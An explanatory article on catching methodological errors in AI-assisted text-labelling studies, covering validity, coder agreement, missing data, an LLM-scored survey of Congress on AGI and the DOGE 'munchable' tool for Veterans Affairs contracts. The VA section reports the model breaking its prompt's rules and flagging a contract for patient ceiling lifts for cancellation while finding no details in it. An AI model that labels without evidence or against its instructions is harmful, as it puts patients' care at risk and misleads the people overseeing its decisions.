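# Catching methodological errors in fast, cheap AI-produced studies of text collections

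## How a corpus study works and where errors enter

A corpus study treats a collection of texts (a corpus) as data. The texts may be speeches, newspaper articles, contracts or chat transcripts. Researchers sort them into categories, count how many fall into each, and draw a conclusion about the people or institutions that produced them. Social scientists have done this for more than half a century, often calling it content analysis. For most of that time the sorting was slow because students or other trained assistants had to read the texts.

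Large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, now do the same sorting in minutes. They can also find the documents, write the code that counts the labels and draft the finding, for a few hundred dollars in total. The steps of the study and the places where it can go wrong have stayed the same.

### Five steps

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspapers that support party A are more hostile to artificial intelligence than newspapers that support party B. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

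The researcher first has to define the construct, which is the concept the study is meant to measure. Here it is "hostility to AI", which can mean several things. An editorial that calls for a ban on chatbots is surely hostile. A sober report that a bank has replaced 400 clerks with software is bad news about AI, but its author may have no view of AI. If party A is close to the trade unions, its newspapers will carry many such reports, and a definition that counts bad news as hostility could determine the study's result regardless of what the writers think of AI.

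*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) separates the "background concept", everything people may mean by a word, from the "systematized concept", the explicit definition one study adopts. Researchers often skip the systematized concept. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, gives the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both defined "stereotype" only loosely, so the crowdworkers who supplied the judgements had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

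A definition can also shift within a study, so that it counts negative articles but concludes that newspapers are hostile. To measure how much the labels depend on the definition, a researcher can have a model label the same texts under rival definitions of the concept, and then under several paraphrases of one definition. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) uses this design. Paraphrases alone cause some disagreement between labels, and the additional disagreement under rival definitions comes from the choice of definition.

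The researcher next needs a sampling frame, a list from which to draw the articles, and will probably use a news database. If the database holds every broadsheet but few tabloids, and most of party A's papers are tabloids, the sample will be biased. Or suppose the download tool returns at most 1,000 results per search, newest first. Party B's papers published 700 articles on AI during the year, and the tool returns all of them. Party A's papers published 4,000, and the 1,000 it returns all date from the autumn, when a chatbot scandal filled the front pages. The researcher is then comparing a full year of party B's coverage with party A's coverage during a scandal, and nothing in the downloaded file shows that 3,000 articles are missing.

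In the third step, a person or a model labels each article "hostile" or "not hostile" by following a codebook, a set of written rules for what counts as an instance of each category, with inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) reproduces a small codebook that Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld wrote for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A student who names the tutorial and promises to read all the materials scores 1, and one who promises to read the five assigned articles scores 2. A codebook for the newspapers would need rules for sarcasm and for articles that quote a politician's attack on AI without endorsing it.

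Labels are invalid when they follow a rule other than the one in the codebook, and a language model can produce such labels. Li (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped the definitions of the categories in three codebooks for political texts while keeping the category names. The models rarely treated the new definitions as binding. Further training on labelled examples strengthened the original pairing of names and definitions, and did not reliably make the models better at following definitions. So a researcher may write that "hostile" excludes criticism of AI companies and still get labels based on what the model already associated with the word. A model can also introduce differential error, meaning that its rate of labelling errors differs between the groups being compared. This can happen if the model misreads sarcasm and party A's columnists are more sarcastic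 than the other party's. Differential error can create a gap between the groups or hide one, and it carries over into any statistics that the researcher computes from the labels.

Errors can also enter at the fourth step, aggregation, even though it is simple counting. Suppose the researcher has 600 articles for each side, with 108 hostile ones (18 percent) for party A and 72 (12 percent) for party B. Thirty of party A's papers may have printed the same hostile agency story, which then counts thirty times. Or the model may have returned no usable answer for some of party B's articles, and the counting script counted them as "not hostile". Neither error is visible in the percentages, so someone has to look for duplicates and check that the hostile, not hostile and unlabelled articles add up to the number that went in.

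The last step is drawing a conclusion. The data might show that, among these newspapers, those that backed party A were more hostile to AI in this period. They don't show that party A's voters fear AI, since the corpus includes no voters, or that party A's ideology caused the hostility.

Even a suitably narrow claim can be false. Researchers usually test whether a gap like 18 against 12 percent is bigger than chance would readily produce, and call it statistically significant if it is. Statisticians distinguish four ways in which the outcome can be wrong:

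- Type I error: the study finds a difference, and there is none.
- Type II error: there is a difference, and the study misses it.
- Type S (sign) error: the study finds a significant difference in the wrong direction, for instance that party A's press is more hostile when party B's is.
- Type M (magnitude) error: the study gets the direction right and the size wrong, typically by exaggerating it.

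In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Gelman and Carlin urged researchers designing a study to estimate the risk that a significant result will have the wrong sign or exaggerate the effect, because significant results from small, noisy samples are often misleading. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels from a language model can lead to both of these errors, as well as to false positives and false negatives.

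### Agreement between coders

Most of the established checks concern the labels. In the oldest, double coding, two people label the same articles under the same codebook without conferring, and the researcher compares their labels. Intercoder reliability is the extent to which the labels agree beyond what chance would produce. If the coders mostly agree, they have probably understood the codebook in the same way. If they don't, either some of the coders are wrong or the codebook is inappropriate for the data, according to Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008).

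The qualification about chance matters because two coders can agree on most items even when one of them never reads the texts. Suppose 100 posts from an online forum include 95 harmless posts and 5 threats. One coder reads them all and labels every post correctly, while the other marks every post "harmless" without reading any. They agree on 95 of the 100 posts, even though the second coder has missed all 5 threats.

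Cohen's kappa, the best-known corrected measure, deals with this by subtracting the agreement to be expected if each coder handed out labels at random in his or her usual proportions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The careful coder labels 95 percent of the posts "harmless" and the lazy one labels 100 percent of them "harmless". By chance, they would both choose "harmless" for 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.95 of the posts and both choose "threat" for 0.05 × 0 = 0. Expected agreement is therefore 0.95, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the coders agree less often than expected by chance.

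Correcting for chance lowers agreement scores in less extreme cases too. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70, but they would agree on 54 by chance, so kappa is only about 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, can handle more than two coders and missing labels. Many researchers treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value, though they have argued for years about the threshold, which surely depends on what the labels are for.

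Agreement can be low even when no coder has made a mistake. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that two careful coders can read one passage differently because the passage allows both readings. A researcher can force agreement up by making the rule mechanical, but past a certain point this makes the labels less valid. For example, if the rule counts every article that contains the word "dangerous" as hostile to AI, any two coders will agree perfectly, but they will also label as hostile an article which argues that AI is less dangerous than people think.

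High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since two coders may share a prejudice. With language models, the gap between agreement and accuracy can be very wide. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a model scored submissions to a consultation in five independent passes, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores, where 1 is perfect) of 0.994 to 0.996. The model was consistent, but it would be just as consistent if it were measuring the wrong thing. Adding a second model is only a limited check. The economists Dell and Rambachan warn in *Measurement in the Age of AI* (2026) that models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to make the same errors, so their agreement may reflect a shared bias.

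### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is named after. It can fail because the model's labels depart from the codebook, or because the labels match the codebook but the codebook describes the wrong thing. Checking the labels against a hand-coded sample, a set of texts that trained people have labelled under the codebook, can expose the first error. It does little to expose the second, because the people used the same codebook.

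Adcock and Collier counted thirty-seven adjectives that scholars had put before "validity". They see validity as a single concept and its various kinds as different sorts of evidence for it, none of them enough alone. Researchers on AI measurement tend to use the list of these kinds from Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019).

Face validity, which Jacobs and Wallach call a "sniff test", means that the results look plausible. The researcher might read the twenty articles with the highest hostility scores and check whether they sound hostile. If they don't, the measure has a serious problem, though it could still be wrong even if they do.

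A measure has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. Measures of democracy are the standard cautionary example. Paxton, whose work Adcock and Collier discuss, noticed that several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definition of democracy but looked only at whether men could vote when they scored countries. She rescored the countries with women included and got substantially different findings.

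Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. If a separate panel of media experts ranks the newspapers by hostility to AI, the model's ranking should resemble theirs. Two measures may agree because both track something else, so researchers also look for discriminant validity, a low correlation with measures of different concepts. If party A's papers score just as high on hostility to the railways, the study has probably measured a generally negative tone instead of hostility to AI.

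Scores have predictive validity if they predict an outcome, separate from the labels, that should be related to the concept. For example, newspapers with high hostility scores should be more likely to endorse candidates who want to restrict AI.

To test hypothesis validity, the researcher checks whether a well-established relationship shows up again with the new measure. Elkins, another of Adcock and Collier's examples, tried this on the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. The relationship was strong when he scored democracy by degrees but not statistically significant when he used a yes-or-no measure, even though earlier work had shown the two kinds of measure to be closely correlated. This counts in favour of the graded measure, but researchers can't then use the result as fresh evidence for the hypothesis, because that would be circular.

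All such evidence applies only to a particular use. Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, held that researchers must validate automated text methods each time they apply them. A model that labels technology magazines well may mislabel tabloid humour. Wallach and colleagues apply the same standard to AI evaluations, where a measure that was valid for one purpose and population must be checked again for another. Published practice falls well short of this, to judge by *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), which found the checks in its sample of papers "limited and inconsistent".

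### What changes when nobody has to read the texts

At five minutes an article, 1,200 articles take one coder 100 hours, and double coding takes 200. Those hours also served as an informal quality check. A search for "AI" in a news database also returns articles about avian influenza and Air India. A human coder would notice this in the first morning, and would probably also notice that party A's articles all date from the autumn or that the same agency story appears repeatedly. A model that labels one article at a time won't detect those patterns, and if the prompt asks only whether the article is hostile, the model may well label a report on bird flu like any other article.

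Fang and colleagues found a flaw in a prompt by reading the cases where a model disagreed with an expert. The model, given a short prompt, had scored ten student conversations for goal specificity. Only three scores matched the expert's, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22. The other seven were each one point too high. In one of these, the model's explanation called the student's goal "specific, measurable, and actionable". It was rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable, which the construct did not include, because the prompt had not defined specificity tightly enough. After several rounds of reading disagreements and rewriting the prompt, alpha reached 0.89. A score from the same texts used to tune the prompt overstates how well the model performs, so Fang and colleagues advise splitting the hand-labelled texts into one part for rewriting prompts, a second for choosing among the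 finished prompts, and a third that stays untouched until the final test.

Human coding had faults too. Coders get tired, and their sense of a category drifts between the first article and the thousandth, whereas a model can receive identical instructions every time. But when one set of labels took months of work, researchers had only one. Now they can produce a dozen, each from a slightly different definition or prompt, and may be tempted to choose the one they prefer. Dell and Rambachan compare this to the 1990s, when personal computers first let economists run thousands of regressions and pick among them. The difficulty is now choosing between many plausible measures that may give different answers, rather than getting any measure at all.

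A researcher can still read some of the articles. Reading a hundred takes about a day, though that day may now cost more than all of the model's labelling.

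## Scoring every member of Congress on AI for about $300

*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) is a study of what every member of the US Congress had said about AI. It was published under a pseudonym in January 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, then scored each member from 0 to 100 on three questions. The first was how "AGI-pilled" the member was, slang for how seriously someone takes the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The other two were how much the member worried about existential risk, a threat to the survival of humanity, and how far competition with China drove the member's views. Running the study costs roughly $300.

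zroe1 plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress. The first plot showed no obvious split between left and right, and the post concluded that AGI awareness is "not partisan and not widespread". It named 21 members as AGI-pilled. zroe1 was frank about the limits of the work, calling such summaries subjective and noisy and admitting to having "vibe-coded" much of it, that is, to having let an AI write the code. The quotes, notes and code are public.

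### Two views under one label

The post describes each of the 21 members in a few words. Five of them (Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Burlison and Ricketts) are "only concerned about losing an AI race to China", and two more (Westerman and Slotkin) are mostly concerned about that. The other 14 are described as having at least a possible interest in safety, though a few of these descriptions are qualified with "somewhat" or "maybe". Sorting the descriptions by party gives the following counts.

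| Description in the post | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only or mostly concerned about a race with China | 1 | 6 |
| At least possibly concerned about safety | 10 | 4 |
| All members named as AGI-pilled | 11 | 10 |

The bottom row looks non-partisan, but the rows above it look partisan. The table covers only 21 cases and the descriptions are one person's reading, so it isn't enough to establish how the parties differ. It shows how a single score can hide a difference by combining two groups that lean in opposite directions.

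A single score is enough if the question is only who expects AGI. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, said the finish line of the AI race may be "achieving Artificial General Intelligence, human-level or greater machine cognition". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic representative, told a hearing in June 2025 that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported. Both men take AGI seriously, but a reader who wants to know whether Congress might slow the technology down needs to tell them apart, and can't do so from the AGI score.

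Some of the evidence is weak even for the narrower question. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes Eric Burlison as saying that AI will probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy could say the same. Burlison may have said more elsewhere, but a codebook would have needed a rule for whether a remark like this counts.

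The China scale has a similar fault. A score of 0 means that the member either doesn't mention China or thinks it's irrelevant, so silence and disagreement get the same number. A score of 100 requires both that China be the member's only motive and that the member call an AI race a serious concern, so it isn't clear how to score someone who is very worried about the race but also about jobs.

### Statements, beliefs and votes

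A reader who had recently started working in politics pointed out that the data cover what members say in public, which may not be what they believe. A member can say they are concerned about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, since any bill has some flaw they can use as an excuse.

Members may not have written the statements themselves. Lawmakers and their staff now use chatbots for speeches and news releases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A release about the dangers of AI may therefore reflect what a press officer, helped by a chatbot, thought would suit the member. It is still evidence of the office's public position. The post's title refers only to that position, but "AGI-pilled" suggests a state of mind.

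One way to test such scores is to compare them with members' behaviour. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (2023) used a GPT model to place US senators on a left–right scale, and the results matched well with three established scales, built from votes, campaign donations and the wording of floor speeches. The comparison is harder for AI because the few votes on it have often been nearly unanimous. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, mentions margins of 99–1 and 409–2. Such votes can't distinguish members who are anxious about AI from those who are indifferent. Sponsorship of AI bills would probably be more useful.

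### The 151 members without quotes

Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, about 28 percent of the 535 voting seats in Congress. zroe1 left those members off all the plots.

If a study has no data on some people, the simplest honest treatment is to calculate the result under the two most extreme assumptions about them. If none of the 151 members without data takes AGI seriously, the share of Congress that does is 21 out of 535, or 3.9 percent. If all of them do, the share is (21 + 151) / 535, or 32.1 percent. Even if every label on the other 384 members is right, the data alone can't narrow the answer beyond this range.

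The upper bound is implausible. Members who think AGI is coming have reason to talk about it, so the silent ones are probably less AGI-pilled than the rest. Even if they are equally AGI-pilled, the share is only 21 out of 384, or 5.5 percent, and "not widespread" holds. This assumes that the 151 members really were silent, but Claude may have missed a local radio interview or a remark deep in a hearing transcript, and the data don't distinguish a failed search from a member who said nothing.

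A modest amount of human work would narrow the range. If a researcher drew 30 of the 151 at random, searched thoroughly for their statements and found nobody who took AGI seriously, the share among all 151 would very likely be below 10 percent, or about 15 people. The upper bound for Congress would then fall from 32 percent to about 7 percent.

The party comparison is more fragile. If just ten of the missing members were AGI-pilled and all ten were Republicans, the count would be 20 Republicans to 11 members from the other side, and the post would have reported a partisan difference.

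### Scores that average a model's possible answers

One commenter asked how zroe1 had calibrated the scores, since models have a poor record of rating things on a numerical scale. zroe1 answered that the scores were noisy but contained "much more signal than noise", and described a technique meant to improve them.

When GPT-4o is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each number it might write. Normally the researcher sees only one number, often the likeliest. zroe1 instead multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results:

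score = Σ (probability of s × s) / Σ (probability of s)

where s runs over the possible scores. If the model gives 60 a probability of 1, the member gets 60. If it gives 30 and 90 a probability of one half each, the member also gets 60, because 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 90 = 60. In the second case the model gave no weight to 60 at all.

"AGI-pilled" has two meanings, which could easily produce such a split. A member who talks about AGI only as something the US must get before China does might deserve 90 on one reading of the label and 30 on another. The average of 60 would make this member look lukewarm, even though it results from an ambiguous question.

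Still, decent evidence supports averaging. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models including GPT-4o judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The average beat the single most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most likely answers often tie. When GPT-4o scored replies separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied in 17 percent of cases on one benchmark, and in those cases the average still picked the better reply about 72 percent of the time.

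Licht, Sarkar and colleagues tested the technique on political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) and also found that it generally helped. How well the scores matched human judgement depended heavily on the task. The best prompted model's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking for the negativity of campaign advertisements, but the best figure was 0.66 for grandstanding by members of House committees, which is closer to what zroe1 was scoring.

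Getting the order right is also easier than getting the numbers right. Two of the models that Licht and colleagues tested ranked the advertisements almost equally well (correlations of 0.89 and 0.91), yet one made errors more than twice as large as the other. Its scores bunched at a few values, and it was so confident in them that averaging hardly smoothed them out. Bunching is especially likely on a scale from 0 to 100, where models tend to give multiples of 5 and 10. This may partly explain why the China plot had what zroe1 called a "strange distribution", though the scale's three worked anchor points, at 0, 50 and 100, could also have caused it.

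Another limitation is that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, so the average must leave out most of the 101 possible scores. The missing scores are the least likely ones, so the effect is probably small.

An easy improvement would be to publish the standard deviation of each member's score alongside the average. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's full set of probabilities contains information about uncertainty and disagreement that a single number discards. The member scored 60 with certainty has a standard deviation of 0, while the member split evenly between 30 and 90 has a standard deviation of 30. A researcher could sort members by standard deviation and read the statements of those with the highest values.

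The main danger of noisy scores for the claim about partisanship is a Type II error, which here means missing a real difference between the parties. Noise scatters the dots, and a scattered plot shows no obvious split even if the parties differ. Reporting the difference between the party averages, with a margin of error, would have shown readers how large a gap the data could rule out.

### What the author and the readers checked

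zroe1 compared many of the quotes in the data file, and all of those in the post, with their sources. Invented quotes were "very limited", with at least one minor mistake. zroe1 also looked at some of GPT-4o's scores and found them reasonable.

These were worthwhile checks, but zroe1 doesn't report how many scores they looked at or how many seemed wrong. Seeing a score first also makes it easier to find it reasonable. For a stronger test, two people could score 50 members from the quotes alone, then compare their scores with GPT-4o's. Removing names and parties from the quotes would also make it harder for the model to fill gaps from memory. Checking the quotes Claude found can't reveal the ones it missed, and one early reader thought some members known to care about the subject were missing from the results.

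Another commenter suggested having separate copies of the model check the results for invented quotes and missed material, and zroe1 agreed. zroe1 also thought that rescoring the existing research with more detailed instructions might give much more useful results than the post's.

The sharpest objection concerned the plot of existential risk. zroe1 had noticed that moderates seemed less worried than members at either extreme, so the dots formed a U "if you squint at it". A commenter replied that the U could be an illusion. Most members are not moderates and most are not worried about extinction, so dots crowd the bottom of the plot across the political spectrum, and differences in density there are hard to see.

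Suppose, with invented numbers, that 240 members sit towards the extremes and 60 in the middle, and 5 percent of each group is worried. The top of the plot then has 12 dots at the sides and 3 in the centre, while the 228 and 57 dots at the bottom both look like a solid smear. This looks like a U even though moderates are exactly as worried as everyone else. Plotting the percentage of worried members in each ideological band would remove the illusion. zroe1 called the objection reasonable but still suspected that the U was real, describing this as a personal opinion without strong evidence.

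### The NOTUS database and respondent validation

Five months later, in June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS published a survey of the same Congress that found a strong party split. Mathur gathered public statements and proposed bills and classified members as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Mathur usually counted members who supported safeguards as critical and those who supported deregulation as positive. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent were in the opposite group.

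The article counts 256 members, but its party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. One member can't change the result, but adding up the party counts would have caught the error.

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their classification. Ten gave interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she adjusted the database. Social scientists call this respondent validation, or member checking. Researchers show the people they studied the findings about them and invite corrections. This can add facts missing from the documents, since a member may have changed position or the one speech the researcher found may have been unusual.

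The replies changed the database, whose first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After the emails went out, anxious press staff got in touch to say that "critical" was too simple and that their member had a nuanced view. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had told a House roundtable in April that without proper thought about AI "we're going to have a revolution on our hands" (Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). After the email, he sent a statement that praised AI's exciting innovation and also mentioned safety and jobs, and Mathur moved him to "mixed".

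It is hard to know which version is more accurate. Politicians have reasons to prefer a moderate label, especially in an election year when the AI industry is spending heavily on campaigns. A politician's emailed reply to a journalist asking about their label is weak evidence against what they said to colleagues months earlier. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, a review of common mistakes in judging qualitative studies, warns that member checking can threaten validity, partly because participants may ask for changes that create a new perspective.

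The corrections were also lopsided. Only one Democrat classed as positive objected, and the only Republican request came from a staffer who wanted their boss moved from mixed to positive. If the database had 134 Democrats throughout, moving a dozen out of the critical category cut its share from about 69 percent to about 60. Respondent validation may therefore have introduced a differential error, but it would have made the parties look more alike, so it can't explain the split that Mathur found.

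The press officers may have had a point, though. A member can be enthusiastic about AI and still want rules for it, and a scheme that counts support for safeguards as criticism will misplace that person. Some of the dozen objections may have been spin and others fair complaints about the construct. A researcher could tell them apart by asking one question about safeguards and another about attitudes to the technology.

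Euandi, a website run by political scientists that matches European voters with parties, has a stricter way to involve politicians. *Three sides of the same coin?* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Each party states its own positions and supplies documents to support them, while experts code the party independently. Where the two differ, the experts ask for more evidence, and they decide if the disagreement persists. Euandi's placements matched a separate expert survey more closely for parties that took part than for parties that did not. This suggests the procedure improves accuracy, although parties willing to cooperate may simply be easier to place.

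The experts' final say matters because politicians can game their self-descriptions. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) studies 11 ways to manipulate Smartvote, the main Swiss website of this kind, including small changes to candidates' answers about themselves. Under the euandi rules, Min's office would have had to produce something he had said or done before the email arrived.

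### Different questions or different months

The two studies of Congress asked different questions, which alone could explain why only one found a party split. A member who expects AGI could hold any view on regulation. zroe1's data support this explanation, because the other two questions, answered from the same research in the same month, showed signs of a partisan pattern. Most of the members who were most worried about existential risk were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to focus exclusively on China.

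Using a model to do the scoring is a less likely explanation, because a party gap did appear in another set of AI-generated scores. The consultancy Penta Group also used AI to score politicians in June, but asked about regulation. Its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) scores 161 candidates in six states from −100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it). Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34, though these were candidates rather than sitting members, and many were Californian Democrats.

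Events may also have played a part. In April, Anthropic said its new model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release, which alarmed members of both parties. At the roundtable where Min spoke, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who is not among the 21 in the January post, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". On 2 June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government review of advanced models before release, according to *AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. Neither the announcement nor the order obviously pushed the parties apart. Some of the division on regulation is also older than both studies. In 2025, House Republicans tried to block most state AI laws for ten years.

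Missing members are an even bigger problem for the June database than for the January post. Going by the seat counts in Tiber Creek Group's *TCG 2026 Summer Outlook Report* (2026), Congress had about 271 Republicans and 257 Democrats in June, so Mathur had classified fewer than half of the Republicans and barely half of the Democrats. If none of the missing Republicans and all of the missing Democrats were positive about AI, the positive share would be 30 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among Democrats, which would reverse the split. The quiet members of both parties would need to hold very different views from their outspoken colleagues, which is very hard to believe, but the data alone don't exclude it.

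Scoring both the January quotes and the June statements on both questions would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the date. Nobody had scored the January quotes for support for guardrails, or the June statements for belief in AGI. Scoring the January quotes on guardrails should cost less than the original $300, because the quotes are already in zroe1's public file and need no new search. If they already show a strong party split on guardrails, the different question explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Otherwise, the months in between explain more of it.

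## Two US government text reviews run by language models

In 2025, two US government reviews used the same kind of labelling as zroe1's study of Congress to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel, so a wrong label could cost someone money. President Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that January to cut federal spending, and its staff ran the labelling in both reviews. They followed the steps of a corpus study, though they weren't doing research. The prompts and many of the outputs later became public, so outsiders can trace the errors.

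### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. In February 2025, an executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, started work for DOGE at the VA on 17 March. The next day, he used AI to help write the first version of a tool for reviewing the contracts, and he later put a version of it online. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and government purchasing.

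The tool made two passes. In the first, an OpenAI model extracted basic details from each contract, such as its number and total value. In the second, the model decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. The prompt sorted contracts into levels, according to *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, was Level 0 and not munchable. Level 1 included consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. Contracts "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, as were those for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), efforts to improve the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups.

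In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about a few pages. The opening pages of a government contract mostly summarize it, and the description of the work may come much later. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. He could still have split long contracts into pieces and combined the answers.

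The tool flagged very few contracts for DEI, but it read only the first few pages of each, where the experts thought a mention of DEI was very unlikely. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how many contracts involved DEI.

The prompt also left its main terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" and "DEI", a fault also found in some published research. It instructed the model to consider whether prices were reasonable but gave no information about normal prices. The section on direct patient care was more detailed, but it still left the model to decide which medical equipment was "critical".

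Some labels were wrong because the model correctly applied a bad rule. It flagged internet service for VA offices on the grounds that the service was far removed from patient care and staff could probably provide it themselves, but a hospital can't run without an internet connection. Two trained people applying the same rule might well have flagged it too, so finding the problem required someone who knew how the VA works to read the rule, rather than a comparison of the model's labels with human ones.

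Other labels broke the rules in the prompt. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services" despite instructions not to. In another case it returned "not found" for every detail it was meant to extract, but still flagged the contract for cancellation. Its reasoning was that, without evidence of clinical work, the services could be assumed to be administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which employees use to move patients and which the document describes as "critical safety devices". A human coder with no information about a text would normally mark it "cannot tell".

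Revising the prompt may have made such errors more common. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past mistakes dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Correcting only missed cases tends to increase the number of flags whether or not the labels become more accurate, so researchers need to give wrongly flagged cases the same attention.

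### Simple checks on the tool's output

The tool's most conspicuous error was valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases the model had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The model didn't need to extract these values, because the correct ones were already in USASpending, a public database of federal spending.

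Anyone with the output could have found this error in minutes without opening a contract. A frequency table, which counts how often each value in a column occurs, would have shown $34 million as the most common value or close to it, with about 1,100 contracts. Contract values depend on quantities, places and dates, so it is rare for that many to be identical. The repetition can have an innocent explanation. For instance, many small orders may fall under one large agreement, and the model may have copied the agreement's ceiling each time, though even then $34 million is not the value of any of the orders.

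Adding up the values would have raised the same suspicion. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts come to $37.4 billion, though they make up less than 1.5 percent of the VA's 76,000 contracts. If the rest were as large, the department would hold contracts worth about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of annual US government spending. The flagged contracts could have been unusually large, so this doesn't prove that the values are wrong, but it's a good reason to look some of them up.

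Looking up 20 contracts in USASpending would take perhaps an hour. If a fifth of the extracted values are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain at least one error about 99 percent of the time, because the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.8²⁰, or roughly 1 percent. The errors would also have been hard to overlook. A $35,000 contract listed at $34 million is overstated more than 970-fold, which would ruin any estimate of savings.

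The truncation would have shown up if the script had recorded what share of each document the model read. That share is 10,000 divided by the document's length in characters, or 100 percent for documents under 10,000 characters. A 60-page contract with 3,000 characters per page has 180,000 characters, so the model reads 5.6 percent of it. Lavingia could then have rerun 30 of the longest contracts in full, piece by piece, and counted how many labels changed. He could also have filtered the spreadsheet for contracts labeled "munchable" with "not found" in every other field, which would have turned up the ceiling lifts.

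### Staff review of the flagged contracts

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he had given VA employees the list with the contracts labeled "munchable" at the top, and that staff had later corrected the wrong values. He also said nobody had terminated a contract "without human review". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said decisions followed several reviews by employees, including the specialists responsible for the contracts.

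The available numbers are compatible with this. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. According to ProPublica, VA officials put total cancellations at nearly 600, and Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 in June 2025. Even if all 655 had been on the tool's list, the VA would have cancelled fewer than a third of the flagged contracts by then. Reviewers may have rejected most of the flags, or many decisions may still have been pending. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen contracts on the list were cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments and one to analyse blood samples for a VA research project. This overlap doesn't show that the model's labels caused the cancellations.

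The review's value as a safeguard depends on how staff carried it out. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract DOGE wanted to cancel, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. It isn't clear whether the same limits applied to his list. Many people inside the VA said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. A log of the reviewers' decisions, with reasons, would show how often they overruled the model.

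The order of the list also matters because reviewers who start at the top see the flagged contracts first. They may keep the ceiling lifts, but they are less likely to notice a wasteful contract that the tool didn't flag. A better test would give them 100 contracts, half flagged and half not, in random order and with the model's labels hidden. Their answers would show how often the model flagged a contract wrongly and how often it missed a wasteful one.

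### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

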